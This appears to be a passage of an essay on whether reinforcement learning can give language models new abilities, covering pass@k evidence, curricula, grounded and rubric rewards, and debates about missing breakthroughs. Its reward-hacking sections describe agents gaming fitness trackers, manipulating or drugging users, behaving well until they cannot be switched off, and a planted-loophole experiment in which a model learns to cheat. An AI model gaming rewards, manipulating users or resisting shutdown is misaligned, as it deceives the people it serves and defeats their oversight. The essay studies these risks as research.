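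A base model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. On a test of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems they examined. Programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

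Yue and colleagues suggest that larger runs, better exploration, and tasks in which the model interacts with an environment over many turns might overcome this limit and produce new abilities. The claim about open-ended domains concerns that kind of training, so their results don't refute it.

### The case that RL can add abilities

The best-known opposing result is from ProRL, another 2025 project, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks. Khatri and colleagues say that the run took about 2,000 steps and 16,000 chip-hours, and that it found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. If they are right, earlier runs may have been too short to find them.

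More steps eventually stopped helping as well. *BroRL* (2025) started from a later ProRL model whose scores had levelled off after 3,000 steps. More training of the same kind brought no progress and eventually made the model worse, but scores rose again when the researchers used 512 rollouts per task. A plausible reason is that a small group of rollouts often misses rare solutions. If one correct approach appears in 1% of rollouts, a group of 16 includes it 15% of the time and a group of 512 more than 99% of the time. When a group misses it, training makes the common approaches more likely and the rare one less likely. However, Khatri and colleagues found that 8 to 32 rollouts per task gave almost the same curves when they held the total number of rollouts fixed, so a modest increase may not be enough.

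Cheng and colleagues found evidence for both sides in one study. After RL on mathematics, their models most often had a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024. But on BoxNet, a task where the base model rarely succeeded, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. Adding programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a programming test. Cheng and colleagues and the ProRL team both found the largest gains in coverage mostly where the base model had been weak. Tests on which base models already do well leave less room for such gains.

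### New methods or better choices?

A gain at 1,024 attempts doesn't prove that a model has learned a new method. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts. Its pass@1024 is about 19%. If RL makes the same successful approach ten times as common, pass@1024 rises to 87% without the model learning a new method. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that making existing strategies more or less common can raise or lower pass@k. The change depends most on how training affects problems with pass rates near 1/k.

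In the same study, the average number of different methods used in 16 answers to a question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL, across 240 questions. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to that question. In one programming problem, the base model always compared every pair of positions in a text, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used binary search, which finds items in a sorted list much faster.

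Sixteen answers from the base model are too few to show that a method is new. A method that the base model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of appearing in none of them. The base model also used binary search on a different problem, so RL seems to have taught it when to use the technique rather than the technique itself. That is still useful, because the main difficulty in many hard problems is thinking of the right familiar method.

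In chess, researchers can look at the probability of each move instead of inferring it from a few samples. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles it sometimes made correct moves likelier that had been nearly absent, but it also strengthened wrong ones. The larger models' pass@16 hardly changed, and sometimes fell slightly. Meta reports that Muse Spark's pass@16 rose along with its pass@1, and takes this as a sign that RL had not narrowed the model's reasoning. But Meta measured it on the training data, and 16 attempts may be too few to show narrowing, since the base models that Yue and colleagues tested often needed tens or hundreds to catch up with the RL-trained ones.

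### Reliability over long tasks

The difference between a new ability and a more reliable one matters less as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about 0.003% of the time, so it has less than a 1% chance of succeeding even once in 256 attempts. If RL raises its reliability to 99% per step, it succeeds on its first attempt 37% of the time. By the pass@256 test, the model has gained a new ability, even though it could already do every step.

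These numbers are only illustrative, because real tasks allow some mistakes and a model can learn to notice and correct them. But they show why evidence from short-answer mathematics problems may understate what RL does for agents. Epoch AI says more RL has let models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference, including many in METR's tests of long tasks. Someone who thinks RL only sharpens existing skills can accept this and still expect RL to automate a lot of work. Discovering a scientific idea that the base model would practically never propose is a harder case, since there may be no existing skill to sharpen.

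### When the pass rate is close to zero

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rollouts all fail, and at a pass rate of one in 10,000, only about one in 625 groups of 16 contains a success. Larger groups contain successes more often, but each success still takes 10,000 rollouts on average. Developers usually need another way to raise the pass rate first.

Self-play did this for AlphaZero, but most useful tasks have no opponent. One copy of a model can set tasks for another, as long as something ensures the tasks are possible, gradually get harder and stay relevant to what people want.

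Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined a curriculum of easier and harder problems with a little help from a teacher model. They first gave the model they were training up to 256 attempts at each problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed. They then had it imitate the teacher's solutions to 20 problems, ten that it had solved only after many attempts and ten just beyond its reach. Finally, they ran GRPO on a range of problems that included enough solvable ones to provide a training signal. They ran three rounds of this process, measuring the model's limits again before each new round.

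Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The gain supports the idea that a few demonstrations can make hard problems accessible to RL. But it isn't evidence that RL found the missing methods alone, because the teacher supplied examples. *CoScale-RL* (2026) similarly collects more worked solutions for each problem the model can't solve until it sometimes succeeds, and then increases the number of rollouts.

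### Mid-training

Mid-training, the stage between pretraining and RL, applies the same idea with many more examples. To prepare a model to repair software, developers could train it on records of programmers reproducing a fault, finding the responsible line, changing it and running the tests. If this raised the pass rate from 0.01% to 5%, more than half of all groups of 16 rollouts would contain at least one success, and RL could continue the training from there.

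The content of the examples matters. Shen and colleagues trained some chess models to imitate only the correct moves and others to also imitate the exploration of possible continuations. Both kinds of example improved pass@1. In the larger models, including exploration led to a higher pass@16, especially on harder puzzles, so RL had more correct solutions to reinforce. The puzzles supplied the correct moves, but the continuations came from another of the team's own pretrained models rather than a stronger chess program.

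Imitation can also make a model forget what it has already learned. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on 40,000 mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-32B. Google's Gemma 3 got worse on every test outside mathematics. The smaller Qwen model also forgot a good deal but improved on some tests of knowledge and planning, probably because the solutions came from a model in its own family and so were closer to what it would have written. RL caused some forgetting as well, but it trains a model on its own attempts and so tends to change the model's behavior less.

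Mid-training works best when developers know in advance what good behaviour looks like and can find or generate examples, as they can for repairing software and filling in spreadsheets. In an open-ended domain, they have to guess which skills future tasks will require. If a task needs a method that nobody has demonstrated, they can build easier tasks that lead towards it, or run a very large number of attempts and hope that one succeeds.

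## Where rewards come from when success cannot be checked

The fourth premise is that developers can find a reward for the tasks that matter. So far RL has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare a model's answer with the right one or run tests. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that this only works if there is a correct answer to check against. Much open-ended work has no such answer, and any check that does exist may cover only part of what people want.

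### A proof, a bug fix, a business plan and a tidy kitchen

A mathematical proof is the easiest of these to check, at least when it is written in a formal language like the one AlphaProof uses. But the checking program doesn't test whether the theorem was worth proving, or whether someone translated the original problem into the formal language correctly. A system that chose its own theorems could earn unlimited reward by proving trivial ones.

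Unit tests do most of the checking for a bug fix. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests, but some are better engineered than others. A model might stop a program from crashing by making it silently skip the data that caused the crash. If no test checks for the missing data, this fix earns the same reward as a proper repair.

There is no quick way to test a business plan. An expert can read it and give an opinion, but finding out whether it works takes years, and the outcome depends heavily on luck. Suppose a better plan raises a café's chance of surviving five years from 50% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher would have to follow nearly 400 cafés on each plan. RL can learn from noisier comparisons than that, but each round of results would still take five years.

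When a robot tidies a kitchen, a camera can show the result within minutes, but defining "tidy" is harder. If the reward counts the objects left on the worktop, the robot scores best by pushing everything into the nearest cupboard, even things the family needs, such as the kettle and medicine. A better measure might be how long the family later spends looking for things, but that takes days to collect and also depends on how tidy the family is.

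### Grounded rewards

Silver and Sutton think the world offers plenty of rewards if agents can observe the results of what they do. Developers often train a model on what a person thinks of its answer. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, because the rater decides before anyone has acted on the answer. They argue that it limits the agent to strategies raters already appreciate. If a rater thinks an unusual idea in a business plan is silly when it would in fact work, training makes the model less likely to suggest it.

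A grounded reward measures what happened after the agent acted. Silver and Sutton's examples include profit, exam results, energy consumption and the strength of a new material in a simulator. People's opinions can also count as grounded if they are based on a consequence. For example, a user who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, while an expert who has only read the recipe can only predict it.

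For the café and the kitchen, a measurement could replace a guess, but the wait would be just as long. It can also be hard to tell what the agent contributed. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent working on global warming might use measured carbon dioxide levels as its reward. Those levels depend on what eight billion people do, so the effect of any one suggestion would be impossible to separate from all the other causes.

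They also mention the hypothesis that pursuing one such signal well enough in a complex world could produce broad intelligence, since even a simple goal can require many skills. But an agent that only maximised profit would not help someone who wanted to learn Spanish. They therefore propose a second neural network that calculates the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, selecting and combining the signals that fit the user's goal.

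### The fitness example in numbers

Silver and Sutton give an example in which a user asks the agent to "improve my fitness", and a reward network returns a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. They describe this as optimisation at two levels. At the lower level, the agent looks for advice that raises the reward. At the upper level, the user says how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the network so that pursuing its reward satisfies the user more.

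They give no formula, so suppose the reward starts as thousands of steps per day, plus hours of sleep, minus a tenth of the resting heart rate. The agent is choosing between two plans.

| Plan | Steps | Sleep | Resting heart rate | Reward at first | Reward after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long walks late in the evening | 12,000 | 6 hours | 68 | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| Shorter walks before dinner | 8,000 | 7.5 hours | 66 | 8.9 | 10.8 |

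The agent recommends the late walks because they score 11.2. After three weeks the user complains of being exhausted. In response, the network cuts the weight on steps to 0.3 and doubles the weight on sleep, and the agent switches to the walks before dinner. In those three weeks the tracker supplies 63 daily readings and the user makes one complaint. Silver and Sutton hope a small amount of human data can direct a large amount of learning in this way.

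Step count is a reasonable sign of health among people going about their normal lives, since active people tend to be healthier. The connection weakens once an agent starts trying to increase the count. Someone with an injured knee can walk further every week and get worse. A low resting heart rate usually means a fit heart, but some medicines and heart conditions also lower it.

Changing the weights on the available signals helps only if some combination of them matches what the user wants, and if the user notices when the current combination doesn't. Someone whose blood pressure is slowly rising may feel fine and say so. The upper level therefore optimises reported satisfaction, another measurable proxy for health.

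### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably learn by RL, but he argues that their proposal would not give such agents motives that are safe for people.

He starts with the lower level, where an agent rewarded for steps recorded by a tracker could get more reward by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker. A much more capable agent could force the user to exercise, or drug them to lengthen their sleep. An agent rewarded for a Spanish exam in five years' time could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's feedback to the reward would give the agent a reason to pressure or manipulate the user.

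For the upper level, Byrnes imagines a system that sets the weights on 100 signals, guided by a person pressing buttons marked "good" and "bad". He argues that choosing cleverly among the possible sets of weights doesn't help if every one of them would lead a very capable agent to do something dangerous. He calls this a "100-dimensional snake pit". In a footnote, Silver and Sutton suggest that one could also treat the user's feedback as the agent's only real reward, with the other signals as a means to it. Byrnes answers that the agent would then do best by controlling the feedback.

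Silver and Sutton's essay relies on people correcting bad rewards. They say people can often do this gradually, as a manager changes a target when staff start gaming it. In their view, an agent told to make paperclips would respond to people's alarm long before it used up the planet. They admit there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says he doesn't claim to have the answers and that a great deal of research remains.

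Byrnes accepts that developers can correct a faulty reward today. When a boat in a racing game learned to spin in circles collecting points, its developers could change the reward. He expects this to fail once an agent plans well enough to predict the change and treat it as an obstacle. Such an agent might behave well until nobody could switch it off. Rewarding only what happens in the next hour would remove the motive for long schemes, but Byrnes points out that it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

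A commenter on the post suggested that nobody may be able to build extremely capable agents without largely solving reward hacking, in which case developers would have the solution by the time the agents became dangerous. Byrnes replied that companies would probably train the cheating out of current models without new ideas. He was worried about later systems, in which RL plays a much larger part.

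Byrnes's objection is therefore more serious for the radical version of the claim than for the moderate one. He thinks a pretrained language model picks up most of its behaviour from human text, so if it seems kind, that is some evidence that it won't turn on people. An agent trained without human data has no such starting point. Under the moderate version, this protection weakens as developers do more RL.

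Byrnes's claim that every set of weights is dangerous rests on examples and on an open challenge to write down a reward he can't break. It also assumes an agent with a lot of power. A fitness app that can only send messages can't force anyone to do anything, though it could still keep urging a person with a bad knee to walk. Byrnes expects companies to make impressive and profitable agents without solving the problem, so he accepts that agents can learn from flawed rewards. But the fourth premise requires a rising score to show that the agent is doing what people want, and he argues that it doesn't.

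### Grading by another model

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes adds that future agents will have these problems because people write reward functions in code, not ordinary language. Developers of language models can already partly get around this by having a second model grade answers according to written instructions. In the simplest version, the second model gives each answer a mark from 1 to 10.

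An older method trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. According to Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, such models tend to latch on to superficial features, such as length and formatting. Gunjal and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, instead give the grader a rubric, which is a list of 7 to 20 criteria written for that particular question. Each criterion is "essential", "important", "optional" or a "pitfall" to avoid, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The grader decides whether the answer meets each one, and the reward is

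r = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

A very short rubric for the café's business plan might look like this:

- essential: it estimates monthly costs and income (1.0)
- important: it names the nearest competitors (0.7)
- optional: it suggests an opening date (0.3)
- pitfall: it avoids assuming that every passer-by will come in (0.9)

A plan that does everything except name the competitors scores 2.2/2.9 = 0.76. Naming three competitors raises the score to 1, even if the model invented them, unless the grader checks a map. The rubric gives much more specific guidance than a single mark, but it is still prejudgement in Silver and Sutton's sense, because the grader scores the plan before anyone has opened the café to see whether it works.

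Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single score. This generally worked better than adding up fixed weights, but makes it harder to see why an answer got its score.

### Results outside mathematics and code

In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical questions, and a separate copy on about 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o-mini graded 16 answers to each question. The best rubric method raised scores by up to 31% over training on a plain 1-to-10 mark on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Both gains are relative to the other method's score, not percentage points.

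A smaller experiment compares several sources of reward. Here the models trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions, and the test used 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL, plain 1-to-10 mark | 23.9% |
| RL, 1-to-10 mark by a grader that also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| RL, rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
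| RL, rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| RL, rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Gunjal and colleagues write that even the weakest rubric method significantly surpassed marking against a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. Most of the improvement over marking without a reference comes from showing the grader a good answer, and turning that answer into a rubric adds another four points. The method therefore works best where someone already knows what a good answer looks like.

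A rubric written without a reference answer still beat the plain mark by eight points, so rubrics may also help with questions that nobody has answered well. But the models that wrote the rubrics were stronger than the one in training, so part of the gain may be knowledge transferred from them. It is less clear what would happen if the strongest model available had to write rubrics for its own training.

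GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers in the test, so the trained model may have learned to produce what that grader scores highly. SIMA 2 had the same problem. The science result is less exposed to it because multiple-choice questions have fixed answers. But a program could have checked those answers, so the result shows only that rubric training can help with checkable questions, which is not enough to support the fourth premise.

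Rubrics made the graders more reliable. The researchers took answers that medical practitioners had approved, made worse copies of them, and had graders of several sizes score both. With a rubric, every grader more often gave the approved answer the higher score, and the smallest graders improved most. Training worked less well with one general list for every question, with items such as "the response is concise", than with a separate rubric for each. Covering more kinds of task therefore requires more rubrics, although a model can write them cheaply.

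The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes QuRL, which builds rubrics for open-ended questions from web material and uses them as rewards for GRPO. The survey also reports that a mixture of checkable problems and rubric-graded questions worked better than either alone. Rubrics can be useful even where a program can check the result. In mathematics, some researchers use them to penalise faulty steps in solutions that still reach the right answer.

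These results support RL outside mathematics and code when the aim is to write answers that informed readers would approve of. They provide much less evidence about long tasks with real consequences. A doctor's rubric can reward a model for asking about allergies, but Gunjal and colleagues did not measure whether patients' health improved.

### Reward hacking when there are many graders

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. For example, a model might look up a published solution, or find the fix for a bug in a later version of the code left in the repository. People who build and use environments told Barber and Denain that resistance to reward hacking was an environment's most important quality. One founder said that checking for such loopholes takes "many many iterations". Reward hacking remained the top concern even though models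 had become less prone to cheating over the previous year. Incidents in 2026 showed that score-seeking behaviour can affect real systems outside a test.

The interviews don't measure whether the cost rises with the variety of tasks, but there is reason to expect it to. Suppose each grader, after careful checking, still has a 2% chance of containing a loophole that a model can find. The chance that none has a loophole is 82% with ten graders, 13% with 100, and practically zero with 1,000, where about 20 would be faulty. To keep the expected number of faulty graders the same, a developer with 100 times as many graders has to make each one 100 times less likely to contain a loophole.

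Sharing graders saves some of this work. One program that compares numbers can grade thousands of mathematics problems, and one language model can apply thousands of rubrics. However, a weakness in a shared grader affects every task that uses it. If the language model scores confident writing too highly, training will reward confident writing in medicine, business and everything else it grades.

### When models start to cheat

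Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which the researchers planted a loophole on purpose. Prime Intellect, a company that hosts environments and RL training, asked a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to write a short text that met requirements such as "exactly five sentences" and "no commas". A program checked the requirements and gave a visible score. Without telling the model, the program also paid a bonus if the text contained a particular word, usually "silver". The total reward was

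(1 − h) × visible score + h × bonus,

where h is the weight on the bonus, which is 1 if the word appears and 0 if it doesn't. If h is 0.1, a text that scores 0.8 without "silver" earns 0.72. A slightly worse one that scores 0.75 but includes the word earns 0.775. The model trained for 100 steps on batches of 128 texts.

In a simpler version, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest with no other requirements, and the researchers tried a different word in each run. They recorded how often the word appeared before training and how many steps it took to appear in half the stories.

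| Word | Before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Rare words took longer, but even "Tuesday", which doesn't fit a story set in an ancient forest, was nearly halfway there by the end. At its initial rate of 0.16%, it would appear about once in every five batches, and RL reinforced those appearances just as it reinforces rare successes. The percentages look like counts out of 640 stories, which would mean "Tuesday" appeared once and "copper" twice, so the differences between the rarest words may be due to chance.

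The next experiment used the same writing task but changed how the program calculated the visible score.

| Visible score | How it behaved | Steps until half the texts had "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| must meet every requirement | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| only the easiest requirement counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| must meet any one requirement | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| average over all requirements | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
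| average over seven requirements | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The model was slowest to cheat when it could steadily improve at the real task and fastest when that task was close to impossible. Prime Intellect explains this as the two rewards competing for the little information that each update carries.

The way GRPO calculates weights could explain this. If eight texts get the same visible score and only one earns the bonus for containing "silver", that text gets a weight of +2.65, the same as a single success in the bug-repair example, however small the bonus is. If the visible scores instead vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, a bonus of 0.1 adds only about 0.3 to the weight. A grader flaw that hardly matters while a model is improving can therefore dominate training once the model stops improving.

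Some obvious remedies made things worse. Banning the letter "v" should have ruled out "silver", but it also made the visible score harder to raise, and the model cheated more. In another test, the researchers told the model not to write about metals, and its use of "silver" began to rise sharply at step 41, compared with step 64 without that instruction. The gap was smaller for a model with 3 billion parameters, at step 53 compared with step 66. Prime Intellect suspects that mentioning metals introduced the idea of silver, and that such small models give too little weight to "do not". Larger models may well behave differently.

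Prime Intellect gives one figure per setting, so small differences such as 47 steps against 51 may be due to chance. The word's eventual spread is also unsurprising, because the total reward was higher with it. Finding a software flaw usually takes a series of unusual actions, so a model is much less likely to do it by accident than to write "Tuesday". Each run had a single loophole in a single kind of task, so the experiments don't directly test whether cheating becomes more common as the number of environments grows.

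Some of the hard tasks that developers choose for training will turn out to be beyond the model. It can't earn reward by solving them, so any loophole it finds will be the only success for RL to reinforce. In mathematics, exact checks leave few loopholes. In a new domain with a new grader, false successes on the hardest tasks may be difficult to recognize, because developers have seen the fewest real successes there for comparison.

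## The view that further breakthroughs are needed

Even if developers found good rewards for every task and could afford to build them all, their systems might still fall short of what people can do. That would refute the fifth premise, that no further breakthrough is required. The premise is hard to test because people use "breakthrough" loosely. If any useful new idea counts, laboratories have breakthroughs every month. Defining the word as whatever turns out to have been missing would make it impossible to show that a breakthrough was unnecessary.

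Under a stricter definition, a breakthrough is a method that more compute, data and environments cannot replace. Applying this definition means choosing an ability and a budget, such as 1,000 times the cost of the largest training run so far, and asking whether a developer could reach that ability by spending the whole budget without the method. If so, the method only saves money, but if progress would stop well short, the method is a breakthrough. The budget needs a limit because, with unlimited compute, blind search would eventually find almost any program.

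GRPO fails this test. It replaces a second network with a comparison between rollouts, and a developer who kept the older method could expect similar results using more compute. Mid-training is harder to classify. A model with a pass rate of one in 10,000 needs about 10,000 attempts per success, which a rich laboratory could afford on short tasks. No laboratory could afford the attempts needed at one in a trillion, so whether the model learns at all then depends on mid-training. But mid-training is ordinary next-token prediction on well-chosen examples, so under the definition it counts as more data.

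Pretraining was itself a necessary breakthrough, at least for RL on language. Han and colleagues estimate that an untrained network would produce a particular five-token answer once in 10²³ attempts, which would take about three million years at a billion attempts per second.

The answer also depends on which ability is being considered. Present methods might automate most bookkeeping but never produce a new theory of physics, so two people can disagree about the fifth premise simply because they have different goals in mind.

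### Human and machine sample efficiency

In June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, published *The data black hole at the center of AI*, about what their systems lack. He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, somewhere between 50,000 and a million times as many.

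Patel rejects the reply that evolution did humans' pretraining, because the genome is too small to hold the result. It has about three billion base pairs at 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes, while the parameters of a leading model fill terabytes. Evolution could have supplied a good learning rule and useful drives, but people still have to learn most of what they know in one lifetime.

Another reply is that children also see, hear and touch things. Including this sensory input raises Patel's estimate to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens and narrows the gap considerably. But he points out that people born blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Gwern makes the same point in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, and also doubts that choosing what to explore explains why children learn quickly, since the things they choose don't look especially informative.

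Size is a third possible explanation, because larger networks need less data. Patel tests it with a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the model's prediction error, N its number of parameters and D its number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. When a developer has divided a fixed amount of compute between N and D in the best way, the two terms satisfy αA/N^α = βB/D^β. An infinitely large model would remove the term with N. The developer could then cut the data until the other term had grown by the same amount, which reduces D by a factor of

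(1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the original exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the factor is about 8.5. Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected the exponents, which lowers it to about 7. Patel rounds the factor to ten and concludes that people must be on a different curve.

The calculation is sound, but it measures error at predicting text. Readers who commented on Patel's essay objected that people would predict text far worse than a language model does, so this measure can't show that people learn faster. They added that a small fall in prediction error might bring a large jump in some other ability, such as learning from examples in the prompt. These are fair objections to the factor of ten, but they don't affect Patel's comparison of what people and models need once they have a general education. He writes that an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language,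 while laboratories hire hundreds of experts to teach a pretrained model a single office skill.

### Why the gap may be smaller than it looks

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, argues that the most dramatic ratios of AI to human training experience compare unlike things. AlphaStar needed about 18 years of recorded human games and 13,300 years of self-play to become a grandmaster at StarCraft II, which a talented person can learn to play well in under a year. But that person already has a lifetime of experience in seeing objects, following goals and guessing what opponents want, whereas AlphaStar started with random parameters.

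In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues tested how much this background helps people play a simple platform game. They disguised the game's ladders, keys and monsters with plain blocks and misleading textures. Without the main visual cues, people took more than 20 minutes to finish instead of under two, and moved around almost at random.

Some of the remaining difference comes from learning methods that language models don't yet use. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing agent, learns a model of each game and uses it to plan. After the equivalent of two hours of play, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games. It failed badly where rewards are rare, scoring 100 on Private Eye, compared with about 70,000 for a person.

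Car computers are small, too. The essay estimates that a recent Tesla's computer has room for about 32 billion parameters, while the human brain has about 150 trillion synapses. Nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is worth, but if it is about one, the driver's network is more than 4,000 times larger than the car's.

Developers can also get more out of the data they have. Training four times on the same text works nearly as well as having four times as much text. In another method, a model learns to write new documents related to existing ones and then trains on them. This gave up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times more original text would have given. Developers seldom use such methods because getting more text has usually been cheaper. Most of these methods use extra compute for each real example. If extra compute can improve sample efficiency, then fixing poor sample efficiency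 is expensive but doesn't require a breakthrough.

Steven Byrnes, whose objections to Silver and Sutton's rewards came up earlier, replied below the essay with a comparison that gives the machine the same start as a person. In it, a learning algorithm spends 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then gets 30 hours in a real car. He says no existing algorithm could then drive like a person, and that somebody would have used it if one could. The essay's author thought it about 60% likely that a much larger EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied driving. He also granted that learning the way a person does still requires a few missing ideas. The two disagree mainly about how exotic those ideas will be.

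### Learning on the job

The parameters of today's models stay fixed after release. A model may take an hour to work out how a firm numbers its invoices and use that for the rest of the session, but the next session starts from the same parameters. Continual learning would let the model retain what it learned from one session to the next.

Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argues that RL needs tasks that are not only verifiable but also "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of a model can attempt the same task from the same start. He thinks this helps explain why models have improved more slowly at using websites than at programming. A program can easily check whether an order went through, but Amazon would block a thousand bots testing its checkout. A laboratory can build a copy of the shop, but it can't rerun an election a thousand times to find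 out which speech made the difference, so an AI learning to win elections would have to learn a lot from each one.

Patel also thinks laboratories waste their best data. He estimates that 30 to 50% of their compute goes to serving users. This use produces information about what organisations actually do and which mistakes the models tend to make, but little of it ends up in the models' parameters.

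The main alternative is to lengthen the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. A new employee who reads and hears 2,000 words an hour takes in about two million words over six months of eight-hour days, only a few times what some models can already hold. If the window held all of them, the parameters might not need to change. Patel objects that the text in the window grows with everything the model learns, whereas people compress what they learn, which helps them generalise. He also takes a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a sign that models trained on short contexts do worse on long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it.

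It is less clear how much of this requires a new method. A developer can already retrain a model every month on recent work, or train a small addition for each customer with LoRA. The robot π\*0.6 improved through repeated rounds of practice, and Xi and colleagues found that a model kept most of its skill in one environment while it trained in the next. It is harder to decide which events in a month of unscored work are worth learning from, and to learn from them when they happened only once or twice. This part of continual learning depends on better rewards and better sample efficiency, and spending more on retraining might not make up for the lack of either.

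### World models and better generalisation

Yann LeCun thinks the missing part is a world model. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) he proposed a system that predicts the consequences of its actions in an abstract form, leaving out unpredictable details. A driver needs to know where a cyclist will be in two seconds, but not how each leaf on the trees will move. The system would compare the predicted results of several plans and choose the best. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) quotes him calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

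Dreamer 4 learned a world model of Minecraft with known methods, so the open question is whether such models can handle broader domains and longer plans. Most learned world models predict one short step after another, so their errors add up over a long plan. A person planning a trip can instead decide to take the train to Paris and work out the individual steps later. A reader of the LessWrong essay considered planning at several time scales crucial to human learning and had seen few designs that manage it. If more video and larger networks solve the problem, world models will not have needed a breakthrough, but LeCun will have a stronger case if long plans keep failing at every size. The problem matters less in software, because an agent can often run the real program with less compute than a network would need to predict its output.

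Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, sees poor generalisation as the main problem. He told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared models trained with laboratories' current RL methods to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests. Another student practises for only 100 hours, also does well, and goes on to have the better career.

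The small models that Xi and colleagues trained fit Sutskever's description, since practice in one environment helped them little in others. But Sutskever claims that models lack an ability that no amount of practice would supply, and in some larger tests, performance in new environments improved steadily as the number of training environments grew. In others, it peaked and then declined. Sutskever is also less specific than LeCun, since he identifies the problem but not a method for fixing it.

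### What Hassabis, Karpathy and Sutton now expect

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and has been chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, since August 2026. In a January interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he said that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs" before artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities people have. He expected them to concern continual learning, memory, more efficient use of context, and long-term reasoning and planning. He leaned against the view that scaling existing ideas would be enough, but did not rule it out. He rejected LeCun's view that language models are a dead end, and was sure that large pretrained models would be a key component of the final system.

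Hassabis's forecasts have since shortened considerably. In January he put AGI five to ten years away. In February, according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), he said five to eight years and described current models as "kind of frozen" once released. By October he expected AGI in two to three years. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) quotes him as "updating nearer and nearer" and reports that in April he still listed continual learning, memory and reasoning as unsolved.

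The critic Gary Marcus doesn't expect AGI this decade. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) compared the January forecast with Hassabis's forecast, a few months later, of 2030 give or take a year. Marcus sided with the January one because he shares its demanding definition of AGI. Hassabis's definition has not obviously become easier to meet since. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports that in October he proposed testing whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1901 could arrive at Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Hassabis may simply expect the missing breakthroughs to come sooner.

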